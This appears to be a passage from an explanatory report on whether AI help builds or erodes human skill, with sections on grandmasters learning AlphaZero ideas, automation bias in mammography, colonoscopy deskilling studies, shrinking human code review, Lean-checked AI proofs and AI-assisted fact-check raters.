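The tests also differed in whether they measured knowledge or skill. People can learn the facts they need for a test on carbon capture by reading a good explanation of it, but reading the answer to one fraction problem doesn't teach them to solve the next. Writing seems to be an exception among skills, perhaps because a well-written letter shows its reader how to write another.

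### From learners to overseers

Nearly all of these people were learning something, or practising a skill they had barely mastered, so the losses are evidence of failing to gain a skill (never-skilling) more than of losing one (deskilling).

The tests also came soon after the practice, and the longest gap was the few weeks before the chess players' follow-up. The Decoder reports on a much longer study of 26,000 students, which was not randomised. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18% to 24%, took about two years to appear. If AI caused all of this, short experiments miss much of the harm. But the students chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were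 already losing interest or falling behind.

A bigger difference from oversight is that participants rarely had reason to doubt the AI. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the correct solutions, and the chess app recommended moves from an engine, so copying was a good strategy while the AI was available. None of these experiments measured how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, and apart from the debugging questions, hardly any of the tests required people to evaluate someone else's work.

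The chess players' behaviour probably does carry over to oversight. They wanted to improve and knew that the button was holding them back, but they pressed it more each month. An overseer who can ask an AI for a verdict is in much the same situation, usually with less motivation to resist. Poulidis recommends alerts that show people where to concentrate but not what to do. In oversight, this could be a tool that marks a suspicious step in a proof and leaves the reviewer to work out what is wrong with it. In the chess app, the alerts came from an engine that could reliably identify which positions mattered. A reviewer who got used to looking only at the marked steps would miss any error the tool failed to mark.

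## Experiments on which kinds of AI help teach

Besides answers and alerts like those in the chess app, an AI can offer worked examples, give reasons without an answer, or explain what is wrong with the person's own idea. Several experiments compare such forms of help by testing people afterwards without the AI. Most use beginners and fairly easy tasks, but in one, some of the world's best chess players try to learn ideas that nobody has put into words.

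### Chess ideas from inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and then in a 2025 paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

As AlphaZero evaluates a chess position, each layer of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, more than 16,000 in some layers. Schut and colleagues assume that a chess idea corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present.

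They found the weights with the help of AlphaZero's search, in which the program compares many possible continuations before it moves. At each step, z⁺ stands for the numbers along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ for those along one it rejected. The researchers then solved:

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

This means the idea must score at least as high throughout the preferred plan as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the weights v small sets most of them to zero, so each idea depends on only a few numbers. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the idea is.

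Many of the results are familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether an idea could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the ideas.

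The second filter tests for novelty by checking whether the weights can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, so fewer than one in 50 survived both filters. Some players may still know a surviving idea, because the comparison uses only a sample of games.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title. Each began with 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, but without an explanation or a name for the idea. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same ideas.

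| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king's position, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, White would have a losing position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea at first, and two of four afterwards.

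Four people are enough to show that such teaching may be possible, but not how often it works. There was also no control group, so the players may simply have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because such players look for surprising moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, but the researchers ran this control only on their computer student.

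The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per idea, but its reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose for eight ideas, stayed level for three and fell for two. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to the 11 extra puzzles solved have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most about three times its standard error, rather than seven times.

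The study counted a puzzle as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so it measures how well people learned to agree with the program. It can't show whether they would notice when AlphaZero is wrong. Noticing could be difficult, because even the researchers find it hard to say what the puzzles on the same idea have in common.

Shin and colleagues found that Go professionals improved little while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study. By contrast, the chess grandmasters tried each puzzle themselves before seeing AlphaZero's move and its planned continuation, and they saw several examples of the same idea.

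### Reasons without the answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested which parts of an AI's advice people learn from. Participants saw two meals and said which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered three different questions about each fact, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards.

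The researchers ran three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two kinds of ordinary feedback. They measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% right to 75% scored 0.5.

| What people saw with the second question | Learning |
|---|---|
| Whether their answer was right | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Whether their answer was right, and the reason | 0.32 to 0.35 |
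| The AI's answer and the reason, before they chose | 0.21 |
| The AI's answer and the reason, after a first choice | 0.12 |
| The AI's reason alone, before they chose | 0.34 |

People who got a reason with the AI's answer learned no more than people who got no reason. When people got only the reason, they had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured, and they learned about as much as from full feedback. The reason alone also helped them answer the current question at least as much as a recommendation did, although that comparison is between different groups of people. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment on a new sample of 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures) and got the same results.

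Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn if they made an initial choice before seeing the AI's advice, but they did not. People in the second row of the table also answered first and then read a reason, but the screen told them whether they had been right, and they learned almost three times as much. According to the researchers, people may study a verdict on their answer more closely than an optional suggestion, or pay more attention to a human expert than to an AI.

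The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants had been told it might not be. The median session took six minutes, so the results show what people remembered almost immediately. The task was also unusually well suited to an AI that gives reasons without answers, because it takes only one step to get from "avocados are high in fat" to the right meal. On a difficult medical case, a person given only a reason might not be able to work out the answer.

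### Making people decide first

Deciding first may make people less willing to accept bad advice, even if it doesn't teach them much. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see the suggestion.

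When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and an average of 48% of the time in the three designs that slowed them down. People also found the right ingredient more often in the slower designs, 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the bad advice still made people much less accurate in the slower designs.

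Accuracy over all questions was about the same with and without the delay (57% and 56%). These averages imply that the people who were slowed down also made less use of good advice. When the AI was right, they were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The slower designs therefore seem to have made people more sceptical in general, which is less useful than being able to tell good advice from bad.

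The study found no significant differences among the three slower designs, so it gives no evidence that deciding first works better than a forced wait. It also didn't test participants later without the AI, so it can't show whether their own judgement improved.

### Explaining the likely mistake

Most explanations only give reasons for the AI's choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of why that choice is better than the one the person would probably have made. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI says that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

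The researchers trained a model to predict the human choice, using answers other people gave without help. Each of the 628 participants then did five tasks alone, 14 with one of the designs, and five more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
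| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw the predicted contrast did better than those who saw an ordinary explanation, by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.02). People who decided first had results in between, which were not clearly different from either group's. Because people's choices varied a lot, the researchers suspect that a model of each individual's thinking would work better than their model of the average person.

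The comparison with no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than 20% of answers right, but only if they had AI help. This probably removed some weak or careless participants from the AI groups but not from the group without AI. Adjusting for the first five tasks corrects for some of this, and the comparisons among the AI designs don't have the problem.

The explanations that taught people more did not make them better at spotting the AI's errors. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 tasks, and people followed its wrong advice 58% of the time with either the ordinary explanation or the predicted contrast. Making them decide first didn't help this time, as they still followed the wrong advice 59% of the time. The researchers think that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, which cancels the benefit of deciding first. Whenever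 the AI was wrong, the alternative it argued against was also wrong, so the comparison drew people's attention away from the right answer.

### Language models as coaches

These experiments used simulated AIs with fixed advice, whereas people can ask a language model for any kind of help. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask for and how they perform afterwards without help, in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Participants played the end of an Othello game with GPT-5.5 as a coach, then played two similar endings alone. The researchers gave the model the best move each time and let it reveal that move.

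With the coach, 111 people averaged 27.3 discs out of 64 at the end of the game, compared with 21.5 for 100 people without AI. In the games played alone, the coached group was ahead by only 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. Yet they rated their own success in those games higher than the other group did.

People who more often typed out their own thinking did better alone (a correlation of 0.36). Those who more often asked for the move did better while the coach was there but worse alone (−0.22). Only people who had explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages clearly outperformed the group without AI, finishing 1.8 discs ahead.

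Participants chose how to talk to the coach, so those who explained their thinking may also think harder when they are alone. Li and colleagues checked each person's first move before the coach appeared, their confidence in that move and their rating of their own skill, and none of these accounted for the pattern. But these are crude measures of ability and reveal little about diligence. An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four had found a similar link between explaining one's thinking and later play.

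The wording of a message affects how the AI responds. When Li and colleagues rewrote real messages as direct requests for a move, all four models they tested became more likely to give a move. When the researchers rewrote the messages as questions about the previous move, the models described the position more often.

*Beyond Access* (2026) is closer to a direct test of guided help. It compares undergraduates learning statistics who had guided help from a language model with others who had unrestricted access or none. The guided group had no consistent advantage during practice. On the last quiz without help, it scored 16 points higher than the unrestricted group, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 33. On the final exam it scored 14 points higher, with a similar interval. Those gains would be large if they held up, but the intervals are also consistent with almost no effect.

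*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares a language model that recommends a decision with one that comments on the person's reasoning and extends it. The second made people more reflective and led to better outcomes, while the first took less effort to use and gave people new ideas. This is evidence only about how accurate people are while they have the AI's help.

### What the person has to contribute

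In most cases where people's unaided skill grew, they had to do some of the thinking themselves. But having to decide before seeing the AI's answer is weak evidence that someone thought about the question, because they can click on any answer and wait for the AI. This may be why deciding first produced no learning in the nutrition experiment and no clear advantage in the exercise one. The grandmasters also decided first, but only after analysing each position in depth.

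The replicated nutrition experiment is the best evidence for giving reasons and withholding the answer. In the Turkish mathematics lessons, hints also avoided most of the harm that ready answers caused. But people learned something from the contrastive explanations, which included the answer, and the grandmasters saw answers without verbal reasons. Withholding the answer is probably only one way to leave the person something to work out.

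The benefit of telling people whether they were right is the least tested. None of these experiments gave everyone the same AI help and varied only the feedback. People in the nutrition experiment learned from reasons alone, without being told whether they were right, but every reason they saw supported the right answer. If an AI makes mistakes, people who never find out which answers were wrong could learn those mistakes too. In much real work, nobody knows the right answer at the time, so feedback would have to come later or from another source.

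### Time, acceptance and who benefits

Slower designs add at least 30 seconds per question for people who have to wait, and they can be unpopular. In the exercise study, people who had to decide first felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw the same kind of contrast before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people feel micromanaged by an AI that criticises every decision. The predicted contrast avoided this problem, and people didn't find it more demanding than an ordinary explanation. However, it needs a record of how people decide without AI, which may be hard to get in a job where everyone already uses AI.

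The 2021 study's abstract reports that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages only partly support this, since people found the slower designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. Choosing tools by user satisfaction could therefore favour those that let more errors through. Users' sense of progress wouldn't correct this, because in the exercise study it was unrelated to how much they had learned.

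People who already like to think also benefit more. In the nutrition experiments, those who enjoy mental effort scored 0.39 for learning from reasons alone, and the others scored 0.26. In the exercise study, people who readily consider opposing views got 52% right after the predicted contrast, compared with 42% for the rest.

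## Doctors, programmers and mathematicians at work with AI

Doctors, programmers and mathematicians spend much of their time judging. A doctor decides whether a mark on an image is a tumour, a programmer decides whether a colleague's code is safe to add, and a mathematician decides whether a proof is correct. These judgments are closer to overseeing an AI than choosing a Go move is.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

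In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years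 of experience on average.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changes the difference.

The biggest problem with blaming AI is that the doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The real increase was larger, because Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors with twice as many patients may look less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

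The patients also differed. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age uses just those two groups, so it would not account for a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of patients.

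The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. In another trial the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. Lost skill could explain some of the shortfall, since the AI can only mark what the doctor brings into view. But hurried doctors or healthier patients would also lower detection both with and without AI.

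The fall was also very uneven. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the drop in detections, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, found per examination did not change.

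Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. A doctor who is trying less hard could presumably recover much faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

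### What happened when Norwegian doctors lost the AI again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

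| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They appeared to keep part of the gain afterwards mostly because the doctors who did most of the last examinations had been finding more polyps from the start. When the statistical model accounts for differences between doctors, this lasting improvement nearly disappears.

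For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The two studies also count different things, since the Norwegian doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye and the Polish figures depend on laboratory results.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using it. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them were reluctant to use it.

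A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unaided detection. The doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved faster than before. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons other than AI.

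The evidence that AI deskills doctors therefore depends heavily on the Polish study. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system wasn't AI, but it had done the accountants' work for them, whereas the Polish doctors had used AI for only about three months and still had to examine every patient themselves.

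### More cancers found in mammograms

Results from breast screening look much better for AI. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read those with low scores. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms.

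These percentages are shares of all the cancers found at screening or before the next one. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, which could be chance. Together, the figures imply that the AI group found nearly 30% more cancers at screening. That would have raised its detection rate to about 78% even if it had missed as many cancers as the other group. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms.

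The Swedish and Polish results are compatible because the Swedish trial measures assisted accuracy and the Polish study measures unaided skill. AI can help doctors while they use it and still leave them less skilled without it. In the months after the AI arrived at the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so a trial there that winter would have shown a benefit from the AI. It looks harmful only when these rates are compared with the 28.4% recorded before it arrived.

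Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if working with AI makes doctors worse when they don't have it, trials in which the same doctors work both with and without it will exaggerate the AI's benefit. The Swedish result could have the same problem if the radiologists who read without AI also used it for other women. Nobody tested those radiologists without AI before and after the trial, so the trial can't show whether their own judgement changed.

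### When the AI is wrong about a mammogram

Dratsch and colleagues measured something closer to error detection in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

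| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital whose AI was nearly always right would therefore see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists, and might conclude that it no longer needed the senior ones. Their experience mattered when the AI was wrong, though even they were misled more often than not. (There were only five of them, so the 45.5% is a rough figure.)

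Radiologists who found at work that an AI was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 might stop trusting it. With a better AI, they would see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them. The experienced radiologists had also learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. It is unclear whether radiologists who train with AI from the first day would be as hard to mislead after 20 years.

### Twice as much code

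Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of completed pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

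The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, so He et al. more cautiously estimate that AI raised each developer's output by about half.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

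| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, the number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, while the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

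The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because good code may not need one. But it would be odd if the code had improved so much in a few months that it needed only half as many comments per pull request.

Reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI-written code. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests got about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get through review than other pull requests by the same person in the same month. Scrutiny per change fell mainly because there were so many changes.

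He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is only weak reassurance, because someone has to notice a bad change before anyone undoes it, and the study has no data on security holes or failures that affected customers. The AI reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people used to catch, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes either group found.

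The results come from one company, which put no limit on what developers spent on AI. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may explain it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors who seem to run many AI agents at once, but it was only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

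In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their code review, and 25% said they used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Most (89%) said they checked whether AI comments were valid, though people tend to overstate how carefully they check things. One developer described looking at the code an AI comment pointed to and then reaching a conclusion alone, which makes the comment much like an alert in the chess app.

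Review is also one of the ways programmers learn how their colleagues' code works. If they read less of it, they will know less when something breaks. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had let AI write unfamiliar code did worst on questions about finding errors. The study by He and colleagues didn't test what the company's developers still understood about their own product.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

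In mathematics, AI can now produce results that very few people can check. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but say that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to take a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution for years, until it was clear enough for a student textbook. An AI can deliver the answer without this process, and companies that want headlines have little reason to wait for it. The medallists also say that mathematicians often choose problems for the skills that students will gain by working on them. If an AI solves such a problem first, the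 student may never gain those skills.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He started with cubes. The differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8 and 27 are 1, 7 and 19, the differences between those are 6 and 12, and the difference between those is 6. Gowers noticed that repeating this with nth powers always ends in the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The attempt failed, but Gowers says it taught him a lot. VanLehn's theory of impasses would predict that he learned from it, and a finished proof from an AI would have removed his reason to try.

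Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many people, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks a "village" of mathematicians can work through an AI's proof in the same way. The comparison has a weakness, because the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part and could be asked about it, while an AI's proof may have no such person.

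The declaration is a warning from people who know the field well and learned it without AI. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but it contains no evidence that mathematicians already understand less than they used to.

### Authors who have to explain their own papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules to address the same worry. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers fear that some authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

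Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the talk with AI, but a human author has to give it and be visible on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Authors can submit at most five papers. Reviewers may use AI to support their judgement but not to replace it.

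These rules test whether authors understand a paper, not whether it is correct. They are also fairly easy to get around. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Short live interviews would be harder to fake, but the conference would struggle to hold enough of them. It received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any.

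STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers spot authors who don't understand their work.

### Letting a program check the proof

Mathematicians can also avoid judging a proof themselves by using a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how persuasive it is or who wrote it.

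The kernel checks the steps of a proof far more reliably than any human reader. An AI can write a fluent argument that hides a mistake from an expert, but the kernel will still reject the invalid step. The person supervising the AI doesn't need to be able to follow the proof.

Mathematicians still need to check what the AI has proved. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this could write a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. Theorems are usually much shorter than their proofs, so checking them is less work, but it still takes someone who knows the subject. If the theorem depends on new definitions, that person has to check those too.

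Programmers can use the same method when they can state exactly what their code should do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A person still has to decide whether that size is large enough and whether memory errors are the main danger. Most of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company would be harder to check this way, because nobody writes down in full what a new feature should do.

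### Learning from AI proofs, or leaving them to Lean

Experts have already done each. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two assumptions behind many results about how hard problems are to compute. One concerned how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done this without understanding the proof well.

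The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a certain kind of four-dimensional space can exist, is at the other extreme. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated 4 December 2026, with a Lean proof of the main result. Mathematicians could rely on that result from the first day, before they had time to work through the papers. They are trusting Lean for now, though they may later learn from the proof.

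Experts can also have a proof checked by machine and understand it themselves. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* in November 2026 that the proof had a Lean certificate and that experts had gone through and understood it. Once Lean has checked a proof, readers can spend their time on why it works.

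Leading experts have good reason to study these solutions because the problems are famous, but a routine result with a Lean certificate may never get a careful human reader. The experts have also shown only that they understood particular proofs. Nobody has tested whether they are now better at finding mistakes in new ones.

The form of the proof may matter too. Go professionals seem to have learned much more from questioning Leela Zero than from AlphaGo's game records. A formal proof on its own is more like the game records, since it shows that each step is valid but often not why anyone would take it. A mathematician who can also question the model about the proof has something closer to Leela Zero, although Lean doesn't check the model's explanations as it does the proof.

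## Experiments with AI-assisted raters of AI output

No program can check a chatbot's explanation of why some lakes turn green the way the program Lean can check a formal proof. Companies pay people, known as raters, to judge answers like that, and several experiments have tested whether help from AI makes raters better at it.

### Checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth. The participants were less specialised workers from Prolific, who could search the web. Some worked alone and others saw output from an AI fact-checker.

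This fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 33 runs remained and 30 agreed, its confidence was 91%.

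The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and raters working alone judged 75.1% correctly. A rater who accepted every AI verdict would therefore have been much more accurate than the average rater working alone.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The AI's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, so Jain and colleagues kept its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

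The gain is small because people decided only about 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly exaggerated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Dividing the work this way also leaves many mistakes unchecked. The AI was 87.7% accurate, so it was wrong about some 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people saw. Nobody would check the other 125 or so, because the AI was confident about them.

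### Help with and without a verdict

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some groups saw only search results, while others also saw quotations the AI had selected. Others saw the AI's verdict, with or without its reasoning and confidence, and one group saw opposing arguments in a simple form of debate. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 doubtful sentences.

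| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The last column in effect measures error detection. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict caught far fewer mistakes than raters who saw neither, even though the screen warned them that the verdict could be incorrect. They did better on the sentences the AI got right, which offset most of the loss in the overall score.

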